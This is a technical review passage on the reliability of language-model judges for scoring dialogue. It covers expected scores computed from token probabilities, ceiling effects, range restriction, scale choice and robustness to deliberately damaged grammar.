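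The organizers' baseline, a single prompt that asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for all ten scores at once, came first with an average correlation of 0.1681. The two participating teams reached 0.1503 and 0.1360. The baseline's lead came mainly from relevance and non-repetition. Its prompt defined skill and talent in almost the same words, yet its correlation was −0.096 for skill and 0.096 for talent. With 120 conversations, both correlations are about one standard deviation from 0, as one would expect from noise.

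These averages flatter the systems, because the organizers ignored the sign of each correlation. They did so in case a participant had scored a dimension in reverse. However, the absolute value of a random correlation is never negative, so chance no longer cancels out. For random scores over $n$ conversations the expected value is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}},$$

which is 0.07 for 120 conversations. A Team 6 that filled in all ten columns at random would have got nearly half of the winning score. With the signs restored, the baseline's average falls to 0.122, and the two teams change places, with 0.060 for the official runner-up and 0.090 for the other.

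The runner-up was a team from the French telecommunications company Orange and Aix-Marseille University. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, submitted four systems: prompted models, trained regression models, trained classifiers, and a hybrid that used prompting for some dimensions and regression for others. All four had an average absolute correlation of 0.14 or 0.15 on the test set. If the signs are kept, the regression models average 0.13, level with the baseline, and the classifiers average 0.01 because their positive and negative correlations nearly cancel out. The official score ignored signs, so it rated the classifiers about as highly as the regression models, which mostly agreed with people.

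Like Team 6 two years earlier, the team saw its scores drop between validation and the test. On the validation conversations they had set aside, the regression models averaged 0.42 and the hybrid 0.5. Regression on relevance fell from 0.79 in validation to −0.10 in the test. Elizabeth and colleagues suspect overfitting, and they point to a difference in the human ratings. For relevance and three other dimensions, the development ratings ran from 0 to 100, although most were between 6 and 10, while the test ratings ran from 1 to 10. Raters seem to have used two scales within the development data. If so, a model could have scored well in validation by recognizing which batch a conversation came from, which would not have helped on the test set.

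The prompted models learned from those ratings only through the choice of prompt and a few examples. Their average was only 0.22 in validation, but it fell less, to 0.15. The organizers also noticed that all of the automatic metrics favored the conversations with Mistral's model, which the human participants had ranked much lower. The metrics were therefore wrong about a whole chatbot, although Plátek and colleagues had still considered comparisons of that kind safe.

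## Reading the probabilities behind the printed score

Before a judge prints a score, it computes a probability for each possible score. Two replies can both receive a 5 even if a 4 was almost as likely for one of them. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to use this difference.

They had noticed two problems with printed scores. One number, such as the 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, usually dominated, which left little variation to correlate with human ratings. The models also printed whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the printed score with the *expected score*, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities:

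$$E = \sum_{s} s \, p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that the judge prints the score $s$.

The probabilities behind the printed score can differ between replies even when the printed number never changes. The expected score is calculated from these probabilities, so it can differ too. If the printed score is constant, no later processing of it can recover differences between replies.

### From probabilities to an expected score

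A language model writes one *token* at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a number. G-Eval's prompt describes the task and the dimension, adds a list of evaluation steps that the model itself wrote beforehand, and ends with a form to fill in. The last line of the form is the name of the dimension and a colon, so the next token should be the score. From there, the calculation takes four steps:

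1. Read the log-probability of each permitted score at that position.
2. Take exponentials to turn the log-probabilities into probabilities.
3. Divide each probability by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Multiply each score by its probability and add the results.

Suppose the judge gives reply A a probability of 0.9 for a 5 and 0.1 for a 4, and gives reply B 0.6 and 0.4. The most likely score is 5 for both. The expected scores are $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 4 = 4.9$ for A and $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 4 = 4.6$ for B, so A ranks higher.

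The third step is needed because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores, such as the first word of a sentence. If these take a tenth of the probability for reply A, the scores 5 and 4 keep 0.81 and 0.09, and their weighted sum is only 4.41. Reply A would then rank below B because the judge was slightly more likely to start with a word. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) criticizes G-Eval for omitting this step and normalizes the probabilities in its own method.

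Two-digit scores can also cause trouble, because some models split 10 into the tokens 1 and 0. On a scale from 1 to 10, the probability of the token 1 then combines the probabilities of the worst score and the best.

When a provider hides the probabilities, a team can estimate them by running the same prompt many times and counting how often each score appears. Liu and colleagues read the probabilities directly from GPT-3.5, but GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they sampled 20 scores from it for each text. They set the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature makes the most likely score appear too often, and at 0 every run should give the same score, so repeated runs can't be used to estimate the probabilities.

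One random run per reply is a poor substitute for reading the probabilities. A scores higher than B 36% of the time, the two tie 58% of the time, and B scores higher 6% of the time. With scores averaged over 20 runs per reply, A comes first about 98% of the time.

### G-Eval's results

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about supplied facts. People had rated the replies for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses the fact). Averaged over these four dimensions, G-Eval's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.588 with GPT-4 and 0.585 with GPT-3.5. UniEval, the best earlier metric in the comparison, reached 0.417, and BLEU reached 0.259. On naturalness, the dimension closest to grammar, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached 0.565 and UniEval reached 0.330.

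Prompted judges did well on Topical-Chat, but these figures don't show how much the probabilities contributed, because the comparison did not include the same judges' printed scores. Liu and colleagues compared expected scores with printed scores only on news summaries. Using the expected score raised GPT-3.5's average rank correlation from 0.346 to 0.401, and its correlation for fluency from 0.339 to 0.424. GPT-4's average rose only from 0.502 to 0.514. The smaller gain could be because GPT-4 was already the better judge, or because its probabilities were estimated roughly, from 20 samples.

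GPT-4's Kendall's tau fell from 0.446 to 0.418 when expected scores replaced the printed ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties in the printed scores, which count as neither concordant nor discordant and so inflate tau. That is plausible, but it also implies that the expected scores put a fair number of the formerly tied summaries in the wrong order, because tau would have risen if they had ordered nearly all of them correctly.

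### Latent ratings and the probability of "yes"

A related method replaces the rating scale with the question of whether the reply is good. The judge can answer only "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is the score. This equals the expected score when "no" counts as 0 and "yes" as 1.

Girrbach and colleagues compared both methods with printed scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models often printed the same score for both responses to a prompt. Over 5,000 pairs of responses, Llama 70B agreed with GPT-4's preferences on 50.1%, or 92.6% if ties count as correct, so it tied 42.5% of the pairs. InternLM2.5 20B agreed on 16.9%, or 85.9% counting ties, so it tied 69%.

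The researchers then tested the alternatives on ten collections of response pairs, where a judge has to score the better response higher. In a separate test, 22 language models answered 1,000 prompts, and the judges' scores had to match GPT-5-Mini's ranking of the answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on pairs: printed / expected / "yes" | Rank correlation with GPT-5-Mini: printed / expected / "yes" |
|---|---|---|
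| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 / 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.30 / 0.45 / 0.31 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 / 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.40 / 0.48 / 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.74 / 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.38 / 0.42 / 0.39 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 / 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.40 / −0.15 / 0.41 |

The printed scores in the table are on a scale from 1 to 10, with ties on the pairs broken at random. For three of the four judges, the expected score did better than the printed score on both tests. The probability of "yes" was less reliable. It improved results for Phi-4 and Qwen3, but Selene-1 did worse with it than with printed scores, so the paper overstates the results when it says that both methods consistently match or exceed printed scores.

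The gain also depends on the measure. When Girrbach and colleagues correlated the scores with graded ratings from people and GPT-4, expected scores did no better than printed ones. Llama's average Pearson correlation was 0.60 with expected scores and 0.61 with printed ones. Using the probability of "yes" as the score gave a correlation of only 0.53, because most of these probabilities lie close to 0 or 1. This lowers Pearson's correlation but does not affect the ranking. A team could spread the values out, while keeping their order, by converting them to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

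Qwen3's expected scores failed badly, with a negative correlation in the ranking test. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models process numbers digit by digit. A program that looks for 10 as a single token would not find it, and could count a high probability of 10 as a high probability of 1. The best answers would then receive the lowest scores. The printed scores worked normally, so they did not reveal the problem.

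Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge responses, failed in a different way. It did not print only a number or only "yes" or "no" as instructed, so neither method produced usable scores. With its usual output format, its accuracy was 0.66.

For such models, Girrbach and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the position where the score would appear. Team 6 had tried something similar in 2023 with badly scaled ratings. The new probes were trained on pairs of better and worse responses instead, and reached accuracies of 0.73 with Prometheus, 0.78 with Qwen3 and 0.80 with Phi-4. They worked about equally well when the training pairs had no ratings and only set a strong model's response against a weak model's. However, a probe requires access to the model's activations, which companies do not offer for closed models.

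### What the printed number leaves out

Wang and colleagues describe the problem as a loss of information. They prove that two probability distributions with different expected scores can lead to the same printed score, as with replies A and B. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur or whether the lost detail agrees with human ratings.

To measure the loss from using only the printed score, the TrustJudge paper checks whether a judge's scores agree with its own choices when it compares two responses directly. A pair counts as a conflict if the scores and the comparison favor different responses, or if only one of them is a tie. On 10,800 pairs, Llama 3.1 70B's printed scores conflicted with its comparisons 23.32% of the time. G-Eval's expected score, which averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, lowered this to 15.77%. TrustJudge lowered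 it to 14.89% by asking for a score on a 100-point scale, computing the expected score and converting it to five points. For GPT-4o, the three figures were 27.95%, 23.18% and 22.60%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using expected scores rather than from TrustJudge's refinements.

Part of this improvement comes simply from breaking ties. If a judge's scores tie 20% of the pairs, but the judge always picks a winner when it compares those pairs directly, every tie counts as a conflict. Adding a little random noise to the scores would break the ties and remove about half of these conflicts without adding any information. Printed scores with ties broken at random would be a fairer baseline.

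The benefit is smaller when scores are compared with reference scores that people had checked, a comparison that does not have this problem. Across four judges and two scales, TrustJudge's score was closer to the reference than the printed score was in 45 to 57% of cases. Expected scores can therefore improve a ranking considerably while barely making individual scores more accurate.

Liu, James and colleagues (*JudgeMoE*, 2026) tested the idea more widely, with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100. Their data covered summaries, translations, explanations, assistants' answers and the conversations in Topical-Chat. They compared "hard" scores (the most probable number) with "soft" scores (the expected score), and soft scores correlated better with human ratings in most of the valid runs. They left out runs without a defined correlation, including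 those in which a judge gave every item the same score, although the expected score has the most to add in those runs.

A second experiment put numbers on the difference. The researchers trained a small network to combine the six judges' outputs and varied what it received as input. Its average rank correlation with human ratings, over ten combinations of dataset and scale, was as follows:

| Input from each judge | Average rank correlation |
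|---|---|
| hard score | 0.263 |
| soft score | 0.310 |
| both scores | 0.367 |
| summaries of the distribution, such as entropy | 0.378 |

The last two rows suggest that the expected score also discards useful information. *JudgeMoE* gives an example on a scale from 1 to 3. One judge splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3, while another puts all of it on 2. Both have an expected score of 2, although only the second is certain. A correction fitted to human ratings can therefore do better with the whole distribution as its input than with the expected score alone.

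The expected score is better for ranking replies, but the printed score may be better for reporting exact agreement with human labels. If the judge's probabilities match how often people give each rating, the expected score minimizes the average squared error, and the most probable score gives the most exact matches.

More detail does not help when all judges make the same mistakes. On Topical-Chat, the six judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.87 on the 1–5 scale and 0.95 on the 1–10 scale. The full JudgeMoE system, which combines the judges' distributions before computing an expected score, reached 0.436 there on the 1–5 scale, below the best single judge's 0.468.

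### When the repair fails

Expected scores are least promising when a judge puts nearly all the probability on one number, but even then small differences can be meaningful. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, the expected scores of Llama and Selene-1 varied little, yet the two judges had the highest rank correlations in the table above. A ranking depends only on which score is higher, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 1, provided the program can read it exactly.

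Sampling takes hundreds of runs to recover such small differences. Suppose a judge has a 1% probability of giving one reply a 4 and a 0.2% probability of giving another reply a 4, and otherwise gives a 5. The expected scores are 4.990 and 4.998. With 20 runs per reply, the judge will print only 5s for both replies almost 79% of the time. A team would need about 740 runs per reply to make the difference twice its standard error.

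Thelwall (2025), in *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?*, ran into this problem with Gemma-3-27b-it, an open model from Google. The model rated 104,187 research papers, not dialogue, five times each from their titles and abstracts. Thelwall compared the average ratings with the mean scores expert reviewers had given the authors' departments in a British national assessment. For 95.7% of the papers, all five scores were identical, and averaging them raised the correlation with the experts' scores by no more than 2% of its value. With the larger Gemini 1.5 Flash, only 45% of papers received five identical scores, and averaging raised the correlation by 8%.

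If the probability of the usual score were the same for every paper, these shares would imply a probability of about 99% for Gemma and 85% for Gemini. Gemma's weights are public, so its exact probabilities could have been read and might have contained a usable ranking, but Thelwall used only the written scores. A short pilot would reveal the problem before a team pays for thousands of repetitions. If five runs on a hundred replies nearly always agree, more runs will add little.

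If a judge model reasons before it scores, the probabilities behind the printed score are a poor measure of its earlier uncertainty. Once the model has written that a reply deserves a 4, the score that follows is almost certain to be a 4. Repeating the whole rating, including the reasoning, measures that uncertainty better but takes much more computation than reading one set of probabilities.

The differences can also be noise. On the 1–5 scale, InternLM's scores separated 31% of the response pairs, but only 55% of those were in the right order, which is close to chance. On the 1–10 scale, its scores separated 66% of the pairs, but the share in the right order fell to 52%, so the extra detail was worthless. Llama went from separating 57.5% of the pairs to 73%, and its share in the right order fell only from 87% to 84%, so the extra detail was mostly useful.

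Expected scores carry the same risk, because they break nearly every tie whether or not the judge can tell the replies apart. A judge that favors long replies may give them a slightly higher probability of a 5, and its expected grammar scores will then rank replies partly by length. A team with annotated replies can test for this by taking only those that received the same printed score and correlating their expected scores with the human ratings. If the correlation is close to zero, the distinctions added by the probabilities are arbitrary.

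### Changing the scale instead

A team without access to the probabilities might hope that a different scale will separate the replies. Kim and colleagues tested how much the scale alone changes the scores. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 prompts from six benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and general chat, and rated its own answers on 13 scales. The researchers converted all scores to a range from 0 to 100 to compare them.

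On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the top score in 78.9% of its ratings, a strong ceiling effect. When scores were converted to a range of 0 to 100, the same answers on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard averaged 97.4 on the 0–5 scale, 93.3 on a 0–100 scale, and 89.9 on a deliberately odd scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Across all scales and benchmarks, 14.2% of the converted scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0–5 scale.

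The changes were largest when the top of the scale was a number that the judge rarely chose:

| Scale | Most frequent score | Share of ratings | Converted to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge mostly gave the round number 7.0 instead of the maximum, so a typical answer lost 20 points in the conversion. A team comparing two chatbots on different scales could easily mistake this loss for a difference in quality.

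Kim and colleagues partly fixed the problem by stating in the prompt that a fully correct or excellent answer should get the maximum score, and naming that number. For mathematics problems on the 6.2–7.2 scale, the share of scores that were more than 10 points off fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, where no answer is simply correct, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Listing every permitted score in the prompt helped less.

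This remedy makes scores from different scales comparable, but it doesn't help distinguish between good answers. With the instruction, 95.4% of the mathematics answers received the top score. The scores may be accurate if most of the answers were correct, but they leave even fewer differences to rank the answers by.

In *JudgeMoE*, each of the five scales had the highest correlation with human ratings for at least one combination of judge and dataset. Choosing the scale and type of score for each judge on a separate set of rated items gave an average rank correlation of 0.187 on the test data. Using soft scores for every judge gave 0.149 on a 1–5 scale and 0.181 on a 1–10 scale. Using ten levels instead of five therefore gave most of the improvement that came from choosing settings for each judge.

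## Role-play dialogues where the judge always gave the top score

When a judge gives every reply the top score, the replies may be about equally good, or the judge may be unable to detect the differences between them, and the scores alone don't show which. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) describes a case in which people had also rated the same replies.

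### The negotiation exercise

The researchers worked with a company whose software lets people practise professional conversations. The user picks lines from a menu, and a virtual character answers from a script. In the exercise they chose, the user negotiates a contract extension with a software supplier. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote an alternative to the scripted text for each of the supplier's 23 replies after the greeting.

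Thirty-eight people took part, half from the researchers' own networks and half from the recruitment site Prolific. Each went through about half of the conversation, chose the better reply at every turn, and then rated both replies on six dimensions. They scored each reply 0 or 1 for being understandable and for using the background facts, 1 to 3 for being natural, being interesting, and continuing the conversation well, and 1 to 5 for overall quality. Each of the 46 replies received 19 ratings per dimension.

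People noticed differences between the scripted replies and the model's, and in 20 of the 23 turns fewer than half of them preferred the model's. At turn 12, the user asks for compensation, and the scripted supplier offers a free consultant for two weeks. The supplier played by the model answers, "You have to see it my way, too. We can't give discounts." Only 5% preferred the model's reply. The comparison was slightly unfair to the model because the user's lines came from the scripted version. For example, the user's next line thanks the supplier for a suggestion that the model's reply never made.

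Four judges then rated the replies zero-shot: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3 Medium 14B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each received the scenario's background, the characters' roles and the conversation's goals. The paper includes the prompt for writing replies but not the one for rating them, so readers can't check how the rating prompt explained the scales.

### The undefined correlation

Gemini rated every reply as understandable, so its correlation with the human ratings was undefined. Lu and colleagues call this a ceiling effect and note that people also gave high ratings with little variation.

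The human ratings were not quite constant, however. If people had rated every reply the same, the correlations between their ratings and the three smaller judges' scores would have been undefined, but those correlations were 0.098, −0.053 and 0.120. According to the researchers' regression, people were slightly more likely to find the model's replies understandable than the scripted ones at the first turn, and about 8 percentage points less likely at the last. Gemini's constant scores did not reflect this trend, but the trend may be chance, since it is only just significant (p = 0.043) and is one of six such tests.

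Missing such a small difference doesn't make Gemini a bad judge, because the scale has only two values. If 17 of 19 people find one reply understandable and all 19 find another understandable, the most accurate score for both is 1. The smaller judges' scores did vary, but the variation was almost unrelated to the human ratings, so their scores were no more useful than a constant score.

At least one of Gemini's scores is debatable. The question was whether the reply is understandable in context. At turn 20, the two sides are negotiating a price increase, and the model's reply offers a 14% discount. The wording is clear, but the offer makes little sense in the conversation. Overall, the human ratings suggest that the replies were nearly equally understandable. They don't show whether Gemini would have noticed an incomprehensible reply, because the set probably contained none.

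### What six rated examples changed

Gemini was the best zero-shot judge of overall quality, so the researchers tried adding rated examples to its prompt. Six examples drawn at random from the conversation worked best:

| Dimension | Zero-shot: Pearson / Spearman | Six random examples: Pearson / Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | undefined | undefined |
| Natural | 0.157 / 0.166 | 0.406 / 0.442 |
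| Maintains context | −0.279 / −0.063 | 0.233 / 0.252 |
| Interesting | 0.298 / 0.345 | 0.482 / 0.576 |
| Uses knowledge | 0.478 / 0.520 | 0.211 / 0.418 |
| Overall quality | 0.519 / 0.452 | 0.659 / 0.682 |

The examples helped on four dimensions but hurt on the use of knowledge. Gemini still always gave the top score for understandability, probably because nearly all the examples had that score too, which left it with few examples of lower ratings.

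The gain in overall quality is less certain than it looks. Lu and colleagues don't state whether they removed the example replies before computing the correlation. Suppose six of the 46 replies stayed in and Gemini simply copied their ratings. If both groups of replies have the same average and spread, the zero-shot correlation of 0.519 would rise to

$$\frac{40 \times 0.519 + 6 \times 1}{46} = 0.58$$

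with no improvement on the other 40. If each example was a whole turn with both of its replies, copying twelve ratings would give 0.64, which is nearly the entire gain.

Copying can't explain the change on the model-written replies, where Gemini's Pearson correlation for overall quality rose from −0.001 to 0.659. Copying six of 23 ratings would have raised it only to about 0.26. On the scripted replies, the correlation fell from 0.632 to 0.516. The replies and their human ratings were the same under both prompts, so a narrow range of quality can't explain the zero-shot failure. A narrow range remained a possible explanation in the 2023 competition, where ChatGPT's scores also correlated weakly with human ratings of ChatGPT-written turns. Trying a second prompt on the same replies is an easy way to check, since a clearly higher correlation shows that the ratings contain differences a judge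 can detect.

### How a narrow range lowers the correlation

The size of range restriction, the drop in correlation when replies hardly differ, can be calculated. Suppose that each reply has a true quality, and that the human rating and the judge's score both equal this quality plus an independent error. If the quality has standard deviation $\sigma_q$ and the errors have standard deviations $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_j$, then

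$$r = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_h^2)(\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_j^2)}}.$$

Let both errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so that the judge is exactly as accurate as a human rater. The correlation then depends on the replies:

| Standard deviation of true quality | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 |

The typical distance between the judge's score and the human rating is the same in every row, so the mean absolute error would not change. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the spread of the human ratings. Averaging over more raters raises the correlation. With 19 raters, $\sigma_h$ falls to 0.11, and the correlation in the third row rises from 0.20 to 0.41. Rounding can lower the correlation because it hides differences between replies. If every reply has a true quality between 4.6 and 5, a perfect judge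 that prints whole numbers will always print 5.

It is hard to attribute a low correlation to a narrow range of scores alone. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), GPT-4o and two people graded several models' answers to open questions from Japan's national school assessment. The accuracy GPT-4o gave each model correlated with the accuracy people gave it at 0.899 in science and 0.600 in mathematics, but at about 0 in Japanese. People marked roughly 25% of the Japanese answers correct for most models, so the models' scores differed little. But there were only four Japanese questions, and GPT-4o gave some models 0%, so it may also have graded Japanese badly.

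A judge looks better when it is tested on texts chosen to span a wide range of scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared judges with people on 300 texts chosen to cover low, middle and high scores, and warns that this choice raised the agreement between them. A judge that does well on such a set will usually show a lower correlation with people's scores on everyday replies, because those replies differ less.

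### Giving the judge more varied material

A team can separate the two explanations by giving the same judge, with the same prompt and scale, replies that vary more in quality, and having people rate them too. If the judge still gives the top score to replies that people rate low, it is missing the difference. If its scores fall where people's ratings fall, it can detect differences of that size, and its constant score on the original replies is more credible. It may still miss smaller differences, so some of the added replies should be only slightly worse. The added replies can come from an older or smaller chatbot, or the team can damage good replies on purpose.

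Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, ran a similar test on translations and summaries. Their main experiment covered 27 languages and mostly used gold references, texts that people had written as model answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' averages for reference translations and for answers to questions were above 4.5. The researchers then had judges score the output of real systems from AfroBench, a benchmark for African languages:

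| Judge | Gold references: mean (standard deviation) | System outputs: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.35 (0.68) | 3.68 (1.41) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.42 (0.61) | 3.35 (1.03) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.31 (0.72) | 3.32 (1.18) |

All three judges that scored both the gold references and the system outputs gave the outputs lower scores on average, with a wider spread. So the judges can give low scores, and the gold references probably deserved most of their high ones. The comparison doesn't show that the low scores went to the right texts, because it includes no human ratings of the AfroBench outputs. The languages also differed, and judges may make larger errors in African languages, which would widen the spread too. But on a separate set of machine translations for African languages, the judges' scores had rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.46 with human ratings, so at least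 part of the variation probably reflects differences in quality.

A judge that uses few distinct scores can also produce a wide spread. Gemini 2.5 scored only the AfroBench translations, with a mean of 3.20 and a standard deviation of 1.87. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is 1.99, which would require every score to be a 1 or a 5. If Gemini gave whole numbers, at least about 85% of its scores must have been 1s or 5s. Such scores can separate good translations from bad ones, but most pairs of translations of middling quality get the same score.

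### Judges that crowd at the top on mixed material

The choice of judge matters as much as the material. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 70 research-level mathematics problems, each with nine solutions by language models and one by an expert. Four of the nine were correct, so half of all the solutions were wrong, and an accurate judge should use both ends of a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two open models from OpenAI, spread their scores over the scale. Two Qwen3 models gave the same solutions scores near 10, so the ceiling came from the judge. The clustering near 10 was worst for the larger Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B.

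Even so, Qwen3-235B ranked the solutions about as well as the other judges did. Son and colleagues had each judge score every solution 64 times, averaged the scores, and measured how often a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The result was 69.5% for Qwen3-235B, 69.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 71.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. Averaging over 64 runs probably helped by breaking ties, much as an expected score does. A team using a fixed threshold, such as accepting every solution that scored above 8, would still have accepted many wrong ones.

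The prompt can contribute to a ceiling in a judge's scores. In Mehrabi and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 27B gave reference answers to questions an average of only 2.29 with the zero-shot prompt, but its scores were similar to the other judges' with other prompts. Son and colleagues tried two alternative prompts with the GPT-OSS judges, and the rankings hardly changed. They did not test these prompts with the Qwen judges, so a different prompt might have lowered the Qwen scores.

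Some judges score weak work too high and strong work too low. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), language models scored school essays, including some from Brazil's national exam, ENEM. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this gap is a statistical artefact. Some essays reach the top fifth because their raters happened to be generous, and a second human rating would also tend to be lower, so the study treats the figures as upper bounds. Adding a constant to every score can't correct this error, because weak and strong essays need corrections in opposite directions.

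### Whether fluency is still worth rating

Understandability is one of several basic language qualities on which chatbots now tend to get top scores. Team 4, which won the 2023 competition, had already doubted that grammar was still worth rating, and Mendonça and colleagues argued the same about fluency and relevance in 2024. Evaluation datasets began to include ratings of these qualities when chatbots often wrote broken or irrelevant replies, and many of the datasets still contain replies from such chatbots.

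The main evidence is the 100 GPT-3.5 dialogues that all three annotators rated as fluent. By majority vote, the annotators marked 12 of them as incoherent. GPT-4 flagged six, but only two of those were among the 12. It was therefore right to give these dialogues high scores for fluency, but often wrong to give them high scores for coherence. In one incoherent dialogue that it missed, a speaker plans to move back to their home country, assures the other person that they won't be in different countries, then invites them to visit. People rated this dialogue 2 out of 5 overall, and GPT-4 rated it 5.

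Even if a sample of 100 dialogues contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, which would matter in a product with millions of conversations. The dialogues were also short and in English, and a single model wrote both sides. Mendonça and colleagues add that fluency problems are easy to detect, but their sample contained none, so it could not test whether a judge would detect them.

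*Human ratings of LLM response generation in pair-programming dialogue* (2025) had annotators rate replies in conversations between students who were programming together. On average, the annotators rated Llama's replies about as highly as the students' own for coherence, collaborativeness and seeming human. This suggests that model-written dialogue can match human dialogue on broad qualities, although individual replies may have varied in quality.

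In the negotiation exercise, by contrast, the model's replies were rated about as natural as the scripted ones at the start of the conversation and about 0.4 points lower on the three-point scale by the end. Most of this gap arose because ratings of the scripted replies rose, while those of the model's replies barely changed. Naturalness covers more than grammar, so the gap doesn't prove that the model made language errors.

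The case for keeping a fluency score is stronger in languages with little training data. Mehrabi and colleagues' judges scored the terminology of translations at 4.97 to 5.00 in high-resource languages such as French and German, but at 3.93 to 4.59 in low-resource ones such as Yoruba and Zulu. Their fluency scores differed by at most half a point. These are judges' scores rather than human ratings, and the AfroBench averages of 3.3 to 3.7 measure overall quality, so neither result isolates grammar. A fluency score is a poor way to choose between two strong English chatbots, but it can still reveal failures in a small model or a less common language.

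### Weak agreement without a ceiling

A judge whose verdicts vary can still disagree with people. In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues tested judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash on social conversations among several speakers. The judges' agreement with people had a kappa of only about 0.11 to 0.17. With two equally common answers, this would mean agreeing on 56 to 59% of items, compared with 50% for coin flips.

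Scores can be at a ceiling even when kappa is low. In Mehrabi and colleagues' experiment, scores for the gold references crowded at the top. Raw agreement on them was high, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, fell towards 0.

The stress tests on the social conversations point to a different cause. The judges detected when a conversation drifted far off topic, but they favored lines in the style of an AI assistant over natural dialogue, so their verdicts depended more on style than on how well a line fitted the conversation. Testing such a judge on more varied replies could be misleading, because it would pass if the bad replies were just off topic. A finer scale would not help either, because the judge would only rank the replies more precisely by style.

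## What judges do with deliberately damaged grammar

A team can test whether a judge detects bad grammar by damaging good replies in known ways and having the judge score both versions. Vasselli and Watanabe (2024), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics*, did this with 100 conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English dialogues. A program damaged human-written replies by removing punctuation, removing stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of"), shuffling or reversing the words, repeating some words at random, or keeping only certain kinds of word. The judge fails if it scores the damaged reply at least as high as the original.

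Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe repeated the test with newer models in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (2025). The table gives the share of replies on which each judge failed. UniEval is a much smaller model, with about 800 million parameters, trained to judge dialogue by answering yes/no questions.

| Damage | UniEval | GPT-4 (late 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
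|---|---|---|---|
| punctuation removed | 12% | 32% | 19% |
| stopwords removed | 6% | 9% | 0% |
| only nouns and verbs kept | 1% | 6% | 4% |
| only nouns kept | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| words shuffled | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| words reversed | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| words repeated | 0% | 4% | 3% |

These models are old, and their failure rates changed quickly between versions. GPT-3.5 failed on 48% of the unpunctuated replies in its November 2023 version and on 21% in its January 2024 version. With 100 conversations, one percentage point is a single reply, so most of the small differences in the table could be due to chance.

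GPT-4 did worse than UniEval on most kinds of damage, but its grammar scores agreed far better with human ratings. DailyDialog also has eight model-written replies per conversation, and people had rated all 900 replies for grammaticality. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.564 for GPT-4's grammar scores and 0.170 for UniEval's. UniEval was trained on synthetic data, and the damaged replies are synthetic too, which may be why it detects artificial damage better than it detects the differences people notice in ordinary replies.

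### Why ties count as failures

Vasselli and Watanabe count a tie as a failure because a program that picks the highest-scoring reply could then pick the damaged one. Under this rule, a judge that gives every reply a 5 fails every time, while a judge that prints random numbers with many decimals fails only half the time. The rule also favors UniEval, whose score is a probability and rarely ties. (The text of the 2025 paper defines the success rate the other way round, as the share of cases in which the original wins, but its tables follow the 2024 rule.)

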